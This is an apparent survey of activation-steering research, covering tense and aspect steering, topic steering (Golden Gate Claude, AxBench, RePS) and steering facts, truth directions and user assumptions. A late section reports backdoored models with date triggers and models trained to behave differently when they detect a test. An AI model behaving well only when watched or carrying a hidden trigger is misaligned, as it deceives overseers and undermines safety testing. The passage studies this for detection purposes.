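*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested grammar steering on complete sentences, using tense (past, present or future) and aspect, which describes how an event unfolds in time. "She drove" is simple, "she was driving" is progressive, "she had driven" is perfect, and "she had been driving" is perfect progressive. The three tenses and four aspects give twelve combinations.

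They used about 1,500 labelled sentences to find a direction for each tense and aspect in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two 2024 models. Their method is similar to averaging the activations for a class, but it gives less weight to directions in which sentences of that class vary a lot. The directions for tense and aspect were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.02), and probes could read both properties from the activations almost perfectly. If a clear linear encoding were enough for steering, both properties should have been easy to control.

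The researchers added the vector at one layer for every new token and measured

efficacy = share of outputs that show the intended property and are not degenerate

An output counted as degenerate if it had no verb or repeated itself too much. To identify the tense and aspect, they fed each output back into the unsteered model and applied their probes. They report the best combination of layer and coefficient for each task.

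When the model could write any sentence, efficacy for tense was 94% in Llama and 96% in Qwen. For aspect, it was 66% and 51%. In the other two tasks, the model was given examples to follow and had to either repeat a sentence or change its tense or aspect. Efficacy on these tasks ranged from 18%, for aspect in both models, to 73%, for tense in Qwen. Steering was especially difficult when the examples called for a different form from the vector, such as repeating "I jumped into the lake" while the vector pushed towards the future tense.

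Aspect may be harder to steer than tense because it usually takes several words that have to fit together. For "has been driving", the model has to produce two helper verbs and the right ending on the main verb. But the future tense also takes more than one word, so this can't be the whole explanation. Neither probe accuracy nor the angle between the directions predicted the gap between tense and aspect.

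### What goes wrong in longer text

Even successful steering often changed what the sentence was about. Given three requests for any sentence, unsteered Llama wrote about a sunset, the sun in the sky and a new company policy. When steered towards the present tense, it answered all three with an introduction that began "I am a 25-year-old". Such introductions are nearly always in the present tense, so the vector may have captured this kind of text along with the tense, as the Yelp vectors captured food.

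Klerings and colleagues measured these shifts with BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning. Among successfully steered outputs, the similarity to the unsteered version was 0.56 for free sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for changing the tense or aspect. Steering worked best on free sentences, where the content also changed most. A common measure of fluency hardly got worse in most cases, because a sentence can change topic and remain fluent.

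Small changes to a sentence can also alter its meaning. In the repetition task, the model was supposed to repeat "He has thought about this" in the past tense. It wrote "He had not thought about anything else", which has the intended tense but means something quite different.

The timing of the steering explains some of these problems. Klerings and colleagues looked at a few examples in detail, including an attempt to change "It is snowing" to the past tense. Steering at the token just before the verb gave "It was snowing". Steering after the model had begun the verb changed nothing. Steering at the final tokens during generation produced a sentence that began "It was a day" and no longer mentioned snow. Adding the vector at every token, as most methods do, is therefore a crude way to change a single verb.

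The three strategies also differed in their side effects. Subtracting the old tense's vector while adding the new one lowered performance by an average of 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. It also made changing the tense more likely to change the aspect, and vice versa. Removing only the part of the activation that lies along the old tense's vector mostly avoided this damage, but wasn't clearly better than just adding the new vector.

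### Easy concepts or easy tests?

In the survey by Wehner and colleagues, all sixteen papers on style, language and grammar reported success. This is only weak evidence that these concepts are easier to steer than others. At the survey's overall failure rate of 11.6%, sixteen independent papers would all report success about 14% of the time.

The survey also leaves out most of the failures in this section, because it counts any significant improvement as a success. A rise from 10% to 30% on formatting instructions would count. So would a paper on emotions in which steering never changed surprise, or a paper on grammar in which steering aspect worked half the time. The papers may therefore contain many failures even if the survey records none.

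Still, some of these concepts seem easy to steer. Almost every sentence a model writes has a language and a tense, so the model needs a strong encoding of both and uses it at nearly every step. The result of 97.8% for Chinese, obtained by changing one SAE feature, is unlikely to be due to a lenient test, because it is easy to check whether a text is in Chinese. The same is true of the 94% to 96% for tense, at least as a measure of verb form.

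Most of the tests are also easy because a sentence on the wrong subject could still get full marks. Konen and colleagues' sentiment scores would count an invented assault as a successful change of tone, and the efficacy score for tense accepts any fluent sentence with a verb in the right tense. To succeed in the stricter sense, steering "She accepted that offer" towards the future should give "She will accept that offer" and change nothing else. The repetition task comes closest to this test, but no combination of model and property exceeded 73% efficacy on it, and even that score doesn't require the other words to stay the same.

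## Can the topic of a text be steered?

A topic is what a text is about, such as weddings, apple trees or the Golden Gate Bridge. To steer it, researchers change the activations so that the model brings up the topic whatever the user has asked. The effect is easy to see, but the text should also stay fluent and answer the user's question. In the survey by Wehner and colleagues, all eight papers on content reported success, but most steering methods scored very low in a later test that measured all three outcomes.

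### Weddings from two short prompts

The early evidence comes from activation addition, the method behind the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made the vector from a single pair of prompts, without any training. To steer text toward weddings, they paired the word "weddings" with a blank space. They added the resulting vector to the activations of GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, testing one layer at a time.

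The vector was most effective at layer 6, where more than 90% of the steered texts contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. It already worked at the first layer and was less effective at layers after the sixth. It also made the model better at predicting existing sentences about weddings and hardly changed its predictions for other sentences.

Steering had a smaller measured effect on other topics. Turner and colleagues built vectors from single words, generated 100 texts with each, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the texts were about the topic. Steering made the model discuss the topic 5% to 20% more often, except for "art". These results aren't comparable with the wedding result, because a text can contain the word "wedding" without being about one.

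In one published example, the prompt was "I went up to my friend and said". In the steered model's continuation, the speaker says they are going to talk about the wedding in an episode of "Wedding Season", then discusses how to talk about weddings. This passes a test that counts wedding-related words, but it is a poor continuation. GPT-2-XL also had no training in following instructions, so these experiments could not test whether a steered model still answers questions.

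### The Golden Gate Bridge

In May 2024, Anthropic demonstrated topic steering on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used an SAE to find features in the model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, this feature responded to mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and the model's features responded to images as well as text. The researchers amplified the feature by clamping it, or holding it at a fixed value, so the size of the change depended on how far each activation was from that value, as with Stolfo and colleagues' formatting vectors.

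Anthropic let the public talk to the clamped model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that most of the model's replies mentioned the bridge, even when it was irrelevant. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison describes asking the model for pet pelican names, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

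All three answers respond to the request and bring in the bridge, which is much more than repeating a word. But people tend to share the funniest answers, so these three examples can't show how often the model did this.

When asked what it imagined it looked like, the model also tended to describe the bridge. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) describes the model as "believing" that the bridge was its physical form. A simpler explanation is that answering the question required describing something, and clamping had made the bridge the most likely thing to describe. Finding evidence of a changed belief would require asking about its consequences, such as how much the model weighs.

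*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* disputes the feature's name, arguing that the feature stands for the bridge only at very high activation and that the median text in which it is active has nothing to do with the bridge. The demonstration worked because the researchers raised the feature to 10 times a natural level. The accuracy of the name hardly matters for this feature, since its effect was plain to see, but it matters more when researchers rely on names to choose which features to steer.

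### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a large comparison of steering methods in *AxBench*. They took their concepts from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, whose features have short, automatically written descriptions. They sampled 500 descriptions for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter model and two in the 9-billion-parameter model. Typical concepts include the Golden Gate Bridge, terms related to apple trees, and code with syntax errors. Most are closer to topics than to conduct or values, though the descriptions often refer to particular words instead of broader subjects.

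For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each one. The model under study wrote another 72 without the concept. Methods that learn from labelled examples used these responses.

The first test, detection, measured how well a method can tell which new texts contain the concept. Some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense, such as a text about river banks when the concept is finance. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

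In the second test, which measured steering, Wu, Arora and colleagues gave each steered model 10 instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They chose the best strength using five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it related to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, as in Yang and colleagues' work, so a 0 on any rating gives 0 overall. Also as in their work, a language model writes the prompts for the prompting baseline.

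These are the main results, with the steering scores averaged over each model's two layers:

| Method | What it uses | Detection | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written request | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuned edits to activations | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuned additions to weights | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | A vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
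| Difference-in-means | The difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | The feature with the concept's description | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Probe | A classifier's weights | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Fine-tuning all the weights scored 0.68 on the 2B model, but the researchers could afford it for only 20 concepts.

The steering scores look low partly because the harmonic mean is 0 whenever any of the three ratings is 0. If none is 0, the overall score is at least 1, so an average of 0.24 means that at least 76% of the answers steered with difference-in-means got a 0 for the concept, the instruction or fluency. The share is at least 83% for SAE features and at most 46% for prompting on the larger model.

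Prompting improved a lot with model size, but the steering vectors did not. Larger models follow instructions better, which makes prompts more effective but doesn't improve a fixed vector.

A method that detects a concept well can still steer it poorly. The probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer. When Wu, Arora and colleagues replaced each SAE feature with the one that best detected the concept in the training texts, the detection score rose to 0.917, but steering became slightly worse.

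Counting words alone gave a detection score of 0.914, perhaps because the concepts had distinctive vocabularies or because GPT-4o-mini's examples shared other recognizable wording. High detection scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that a method has found how the model encodes a topic.

### Closing the gap to prompting

Much of the gap came from how researchers trained the vectors. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed reference-free preference steering (RePS), which builds on BiPO, the output-optimisation method that Cao and colleagues used for power-seeking. BiPO keeps the steered model close to the original. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when steering topics, because the original model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

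RePS removes that constraint. Let y be the plain answer, y* the answer with the topic, and L the length of an answer in tokens. Training raises

β log P(y*) / L(y*) − log P(y) / L(y)

where both probabilities come from the steered model. The weight β is log P(y) − log P(y*) in the unsteered model, or 1 if that difference is smaller than 1. If the unsteered log-probabilities are −40 for the plain answer and −70 for the one with the topic, β is 30. Unlikely combinations of topic and question therefore get more weight. RePS also trains the same vector for removal, so that taking its direction out of the activations makes the plain answer more likely.

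The table compares vectors trained with RePS to prompting, on AxBench concepts:

| Model | Layer | Prompting | RePS vector | Vector's share of the prompting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 108% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 | 82% |

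At layer 20 of the 9B model, difference-in-means had reached only 30% of the prompting score, and ReFT-r1 had reached 59%. The tests on the two Gemma 3 models, released in 2025, used 100 concepts and allowed longer answers, so their absolute scores aren't comparable with the others. But the vectors still scored about a sixth lower than prompting on these larger models.

RePS accounts for only part of the improvement. A vector trained just to predict answers that contain the topic scored 1.228 on the 27B model, almost as much as RePS. At layer 20 of the 9B model, this simpler training scored 0.788, while a vector trained with a very similar objective scored 0.024 at the same layer in the original AxBench experiment. The later experiment varied the steering strength during training and searched more thoroughly for good settings. Both experiments used the same topics, so the near-zero score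 in AxBench can't mean that those topics were impossible to steer.

The choice of layer mattered too. On the 9B model, prompting did equally well on both sets of concepts, so harder concepts probably don't explain why the vectors did so much worse at layer 31. This fits Robertson and colleagues' warning that testing at a fixed layer can make steering look worse than it is.

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to produce the steering vectors. The network takes a description of the concept and, in the best version, the steered model's activations for the user's request, and outputs a vector specific to those inputs. After training on about 16,000 descriptions, it scored 1.091 on the 9B model for concepts seen in training, compared with 1.075 for prompting. For new concepts, it scored 0.934, compared with 1.091 for prompting.

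Steering has therefore caught up with prompting on familiar concepts, but the method resembles prompting, because the second network is a shortened and retrained copy of the language model and is given the concept in words. Its success shows that a vector added at one layer can bring in a topic without ruining the answer, but not that each topic has one direction that works for every request. The network's score for familiar concepts fell to 0.751 when it wasn't given the request, which suggests that the best vector for a topic depends on the request.

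Vectors can also suppress a topic. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave models requests that called for a concept and tried to keep it out of the answers. A written instruction to avoid the concept worked better than a RePS vector, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B model. When users told the model to ignore its instructions, the vector scored 0.734 and the better of two prompts scored 0.275. That second test used 20 rules about the form of the answer instead of topics, but users may be equally unable to turn off a vector that suppresses a topic.

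### Were SAE features treated unfairly?

AxBench seemed to favour SAE features because every concept in it came from the description of one. Their poor results could mean that the features are bad for steering or that their descriptions are bad. Wu, Arora and colleagues themselves partly blamed the descriptions.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many features respond to a topic without causing the model to write about it. They call these "input features" and distinguish them from "output features", which change the words the model produces. One feature in Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though continuing from "primary", instead of writing about anything primary.

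To find output features, they convert a feature's direction into word scores and take the top 20 words. They then amplify the feature once, on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and calculate

(1 − r/V) p

where r is the rank of the highest-ranked of those 20 words, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in this number caused by steering. A feature for hair scored 0.81, and the one for "primary" scored almost 0. High output scores were rare in the first half of the model and more common in later layers.

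On AxBench, SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 got steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9B model and 0.470 at layer 31, about three times the original 0.191 and 0.140. However, Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 when they repeated the experiment without selecting features, perhaps because they sampled different instructions. This difference from the original scores accounts for most of the improvement at layer 31. The higher averages also seem to cover only concepts whose features passed the threshold, while the competing methods had to steer every concept. If a topic's feature fails the threshold, the user is warned but still has no way to steer that topic.

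In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the feature descriptions with topic tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. A feature was labelled "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and chose a separate steering strength for each.

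Features labelled this way scored close to LoRA's original AxBench result on several forums, though still below prompting. The labels may also have been easier to steer towards, because the prompting scores rose as well. Like Arad and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen tested topics where they had already found a promising feature, but the two groups disagree about what makes a feature promising. Leaving out the output score made little difference to Jørgensen and Hansen's results, which suggests that a label checked against real posts is already a good guide to what a feature will do.

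Newer work confirms that choosing features is difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several ways to rank features on three tasks, including sentiment. Adding more top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering, whichever ranking method was used, because some features had little effect or the wrong one. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the share of features that did not respond at any tested strength ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9B model to 46% at layer 36.

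The replies show that AxBench underestimated SAE features, but not that an SAE has a working feature for any topic a user names. A trained vector is safer for a topic chosen in advance, because the researcher only has to collect examples.

### Mentioning the topic, writing well and answering

An overall score can't show why an answer failed. Suppose a user asks a model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge how to boil an egg. The model could give a good recipe that never mentions the bridge, write a fluent history of the bridge that never mentions eggs, or repeat the word "bridge" 50 times. All three answers get 0 on AxBench, but the first needs stronger steering and the other two need weaker steering.

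The hair feature shows these stages. Arad and colleagues prompted the model with "She saw a". With weak steering, it continued with a woman dressed in black. At the best strength, it wrote about a girl in the crowd with messy hair, and at a high strength it just repeated "hair". The last text would score highest on a count of topic words.

In AxBench, stronger steering lowered the instruction rating for every method. The concept rating mostly kept rising with strength in later layers but rose and then fell in earlier ones.

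Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that answering the question and writing fluently are now harder than expressing the concept. Their SAE features came close to prompting on the concept rating but remained behind on the overall score, so the rest of the gap must come from the other two ratings. But Jørgensen and Hansen also found errors in the concept rating, where the judge gave a 0 to several texts that clearly matched the label or came close to it.

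How much these losses matter depends on the use. A teacher who wants maths problems about football needs the topic, fluent text and a correct problem, so prompting is the better choice for now. Someone studying what a feature represents may only need the text to mention the topic. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend SAE steering mainly for studying features, because they regard it as controlled damage to the model.

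## Can knowledge and beliefs be steered?

A vector for the Golden Gate Bridge makes a model talk about the bridge, but it is not designed to change which city the model puts the bridge in. Researchers who steer knowledge have at least four goals: to change a fact the model recalls, to change whether it treats a statement as true, to change what it assumes about its situation (such as who the user is), and to remove knowledge. Here, saying that a model believes something means only that it answers as if that thing were true.

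Wehner and colleagues give a total for knowledge and beliefs, but readers can infer little from it about any one of the four goals because the goals differ so much.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tried to make Llama 2 13B Chat place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They had the model write sentences about the tower being in Paris, replaced "Paris" with "Rome" in copies of those sentences, and built a vector from the differences in activations. With the vector added, the model placed the tower in Rome. In one published example, its output also put the tower and the Louvre in different places, because it kept the Louvre in Paris.

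This suggests that the vector did more than make the word "Rome" more likely. But the published evidence is a few sample answers about one fact, with no success rate.

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome may also bring in other things the model associates with Rome. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) lists the internal features most closely linked to this change, and some of them are most active on passages about Roman history, such as one on rival popes in Rome and Avignon.

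### Learning to write facts into activations

Building a new vector by hand for every fact would be slow. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, trained a general editor, REMEDI, that turns a written statement into a change to the activations. It replaces the activation at the last token of an entity's name with

z = h(entity) + W h(attribute) + b

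Here h(attribute) is the model's average activation over the words that state the new fact, such as "plays the oboe". The matrix W and the constant b are the same for every fact, and training sets them. One training example pairs the prompt "John went to work at" with the attribute "plays the oboe" and the target "the concert hall". Training minimises

loss = −log P(new answer) + λ₁ log P(old answer) + λ₂ KL

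The KL term measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions for the tokens between the name and the answer. Without it, the editor could succeed by making the model write the new answer everywhere.

Hernandez and colleagues trained the editor on 5,000 examples from CounterFact, a collection of false facts such as "Megan Rapinoe plays tennis", and tested it on 5,000 others. The model was GPT-J, from 2021. They compared REMEDI with simply stating the new fact in the prompt, with fine-tuning, and with ROME, a method that edits a fact in the model's weights:

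| Method | New answer more likely than old | Other entities unaffected | Similarity to the entity's original description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact stated in the prompt | 80.2% | 100% | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2% | 100% | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100% | 79.1% | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 10.6% | 28.6 |

REMEDI scores perfectly on prompts about other entities because it changes only the activation for the entity being edited, so those prompts run without any edit. A harder test would mention both entities in one prompt, as the Louvre example did.

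REMEDI also beat prompting on Llama 2 13B, by 98% to 84%. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 could already handle most of their examples when the fact was in the prompt, but they expected stronger models to make the same errors on more complicated prompts. REMEDI's advantage over prompting therefore applies mainly to the models of that time.

### Do the consequences follow?

The CounterFact score only compares the new answer with the old one on a reworded prompt, so it can't show whether the model's answers to related questions change to match.

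One of REMEDI's examples shows how hard it is to judge such answers. After an edit that made the mathematician Leonhard Euler work in opera, GPT-J wrote that he was born in Venice and had studied in Rome. Hernandez and colleagues point out that this fits the association between opera and Italy. But an opera composer can come from anywhere, and the edit did not concern Euler's birthplace, so the model should have kept it in Switzerland rather than replace it with a place that merely sounded plausible.

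"Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models" tests whether adding a feature to an everyday concept also makes related features more likely. For example, if olives are made of metal, they are more likely to be shiny and less likely to be edible. The test used human descriptions of 541 concepts. Adding a feature with REMEDI raised the probability of related features by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 for stating the new feature in the prompt. The probability of unrelated features rose by only 0.2 points. The probability of the concept's original features changed little on average, but some rose and others fell, perhaps because they conflicted with the added feature.

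For this experiment, Hernandez and colleagues gave the editor one feature and trained it to make another feature that often occurs with it more likely. The test pairs were new, so the editor had learned something general about which features go together. But these results don't show that a changed fact spreads to its consequences when the editor hasn't been trained to spread it.

An edit to one entity also can't change some of the facts that should follow from it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location in the model doesn't change what the model names as Seattle's iconic landmark. REMEDI should have the same problem, because it acts on the entity's name, and the question "What is the most famous landmark in Rome?" doesn't contain the words "Eiffel Tower".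 Meng and colleagues also warn that a successfully edited model still produces plausible new facts that have no basis, much as GPT-J did with Euler.

### A direction for truth

A researcher can also try to change whether the model treats any given statement as true, instead of changing one fact. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) looked for a direction in the activations of Llama 2 models that separates true statements from false ones.

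The researchers first looked for where a model stores whether a statement is true. They gave it a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked whether it was true or false. They then replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Some of the activations that most affected the answer were at the end of the statement, including at its full stop. A full stop has little meaning of its own, so these activations probably summarise the sentence before it.

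Marks and Tegmark recorded the activations there for many simple statements and subtracted the mean for false ones from the mean for true ones. To test the resulting direction, they used statements on a different subject. They built it from sentences about cities, then added it while the model read false translations such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) when the model labels the statements. The effect is

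effect = (D for false statements with steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it did true ones. If D is −0.8 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.4 for false ones after steering, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction built from city statements and their negations had an effect of 0.85. Subtracting it from true statements had the opposite effect, of 0.97. A probe trained by logistic regression classified statements about as accurately as this direction did, but using the probe's weights as the steering direction gave effects of only 0.33 and 0.52.

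Some of the truth direction's effect could come from making a statement seem likely. Marks and Tegmark also built a direction by contrasting likely and unlikely endings in text unrelated to facts. This direction was poor at telling true statements from false ones in general, yet it had an effect of 0.70 on false statements and 0.54 on true ones. They suggest that this is because true translations are also much more probable as text. The truth direction still worked better than the direction for likely text.

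The test also measures only how the model labels a statement. A model that treats "carne means goat" as true should also translate "carne" as "goat" on a menu, but this was not checked.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing whether steering a belief affects what a model concludes from it. They gave models pairs of sentences, such as a description of four children playing in water followed by the claim that the children are wet. Moving the description's activation along a truth direction also shifted the claim's position along that direction. This suggests that models use the direction when they draw conclusions. But irrelevant sentences often shifted the claim's position too, and the study measured that position rather than the models' answers.

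### Where truth directions stop working

Since then, researchers have mostly tested whether a direction found on one kind of statement can also classify other kinds. They usually use the same score that AxBench used for detection, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the direction ranks every false statement above every true one.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new sentences of that kind. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its score was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. The probe had learned something that true affirmative sentences share with false negated ones, such as pairing a city with its own country. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Steering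 with a vector from an early layer could make false negated sentences look truer, which is a good reason to test steering on negations.

The probes also failed when the model had to do more than recall facts. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation did much worse with two or three. The direction also changed with the instructions. When the prompt asked whether a simple factual statement was correct, the direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

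Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that when a statement is negated, more capable models represent truth more consistently than less capable ones. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on single statements work on short conversations that end with a lie, but work poorly on longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. Ending every conversation with the same request to think about truths and lies helped considerably.

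In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the successes with the failures. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data together worked on everything, including those lies. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones, and that training on one kind of statement may fail to find a general one.

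Most of this work tests whether a direction can detect truth. How well a direction detects a concept often doesn't predict how well it steers the model, as AxBench showed for topics, so a probe's failure to detect truth doesn't prove that steering would fail.

### What a model assumes about its user

A chatbot may answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, steered what Llama 2 13B Chat inferred about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users whose attributes were known and trained probes on the activations.

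They compared two kinds of probe. For "reading" probes, they appended a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the activation at its end. For "control" probes, they used the end of the user's last message, where the model is about to answer the actual request. They then added each probe's weights to the activations while the model answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 saw two answers, steered towards contrasting users, and had to match each one to its user:

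| Attribute | Success with control probes | Success with reading probes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | 93% | 80% |
| Education | 100% | 87% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% |

Guessing would succeed about half the time, so steering clearly affected the answers. The reading probes were slightly better at identifying users but worse at steering, probably because the model uses the information differently when it answers a request than when it completes a sentence about the user. But the test was fairly easy because it contrasted groups as far apart as adolescents and older adults. A few words in a younger or more formal tone might have let GPT-4 tell the answers apart.

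In another example, steering changed more than tone. When asked how to travel to Hawaii, the unsteered model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues steered it to assume that the user had low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights. The changed assumption affected a practical recommendation, as a real belief about the user would, but it also made the answer false. A considerate adviser might suggest a cheaper route to someone with little money and would still admit that the expensive one exists.

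Chen and colleagues built a dashboard where users can see and correct these inferences. Steering suits this task because the user supplies the correct value and only the model's inference has to change.

### The date, and whether it is a test

Models also infer when a conversation is taking place. Price and others (2024) trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The trigger was news from after the model's training data ended. A steering vector for the date changed how often the hidden behaviour appeared. This is better evidence of a changed belief than a different answer to "What year is it?" would be, because the model acted on the new date. However, these models had been trained to behave differently depending on the date, so such a vector might have less effect on an ordinary model's behaviour.

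A model may also encode whether it is being tested or in real use. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it detected a test. Research from 2025 found that probes can often distinguish the two situations, and that steering can affect behavior that depends on the difference. For example, Hua and others (2025) trained a model to act differently in tests, and steering made it act more as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained signs of a test.

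Such results are harder to interpret in a model without that special training. Test prompts are often artificial or involve unusual dilemmas, so a vector built from them may encode artificiality rather than the assumption of being tested. If steering changes the model's behavior, researchers still have to rule out that the vector just made it more careless or compliant. A vector built from artificial text that isn't a test would be a useful comparison.

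### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

A model can get information from its training or from the prompt, and the two may conflict. Suppose that a document in the prompt says that Australia's capital is Sydney, while the model learned that it is Canberra. To steer between these sources, a researcher can collect many such conflicts and compute

v = average activation when the answer follows the prompt − average activation when it follows stored knowledge

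Adding v should favour Sydney, and subtracting it should favour Canberra. The vector only has to affect which of two available answers the model uses and contains neither name, so one vector could work for many questions. Zhao and others (2024) applied this idea with SAE features instead of a plain difference in means, and could push models towards either source.

REMEDI handles the same problem one entity at a time. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J a sentence from someone's biography and asked for the person's occupation. GPT-J often failed to use the sentence, and in one case it answered "nurse" for a woman even though the sentence mentioned her law office. It ranked the right occupation first among 28 options 55% of the time. That rose to 71% when REMEDI wrote the information from the same sentence into the activation for the person's name. Llama 2 13B made better use of the biography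 without REMEDI, and adding REMEDI raised its accuracy only from 71% to 72%.

They also used REMEDI to predict when a model would ignore its prompt. If the activation for "London Bridge" had a larger dot product with the vector for "located in London" than with the one for "located in Arizona", they predicted that the model would ignore a prompt whose context puts the bridge in Arizona. These predictions beat several alternatives but were weak, with a correlation of 0.24 between predicted and actual errors. They had trained REMEDI only on prompts without such context, so the result gives some support to the idea that models encode facts learned in training and facts given in the prompt in similar ways.

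None of these methods determines which source is right. A user who pastes in an up-to-date company handbook wants the model to follow the prompt, but a user who pastes in a hoax needs it to rely on what it learned in training. Always steering the model towards the same source will be wrong in one of these cases.

### Suppressing knowledge or removing it

Unlearning aims to make a model lose knowledge, such as private data or dangerous technical information. Activation steering can stop this knowledge from appearing in the output, but it can't strictly remove it, because the weights stay the same and the knowledge comes back as soon as the user switches the steering off.

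Zou and colleagues tested this with famous quotations that Llama 2 13B had memorised. They found one direction by contrasting well-known quotes with invented ones, and another by contrasting the openings of famous books with invented openings. Without steering, the model completed 89.3% of the test quotes word for word. Subtracting the quote direction reduced this to 47.6%, and subtracting the book-opening direction reduced it to 37.9%, while random vectors left it above 85%. Both directions therefore affected memorised text in general, though the model still completed more than a third of the quotes exactly. A model that no longer reproduces a quote may also still be able to identify it or its author.

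Other methods use activations to guide a lasting change to the weights. Nathaniel Li and others (2024) fine-tuned models so that their activations on hazardous topics moved towards a random direction. Accuracy on questions about those topics fell close to chance, with little loss of general knowledge. Łucki and others (2024) then showed that much of the hazardous knowledge was still in the models, since a little further training on unrelated text could restore it. Farrell and others (2024) turned down SAE features instead, and found side effects at least as large as those of Li's method.

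The results are mixed partly because "unlearned" can mean either that a model fails a test on some information or that nobody can recover that information from the model. Steering has met the first, weaker standard in some cases, but there is no good evidence that it has met the second.

### Selecting information and supplying it

A truth vector can help only if the model already has the right information. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with about 1,000 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with directions for particular kinds of truth raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which is an increase of about 5% in the ratio itself. The general truth direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07.

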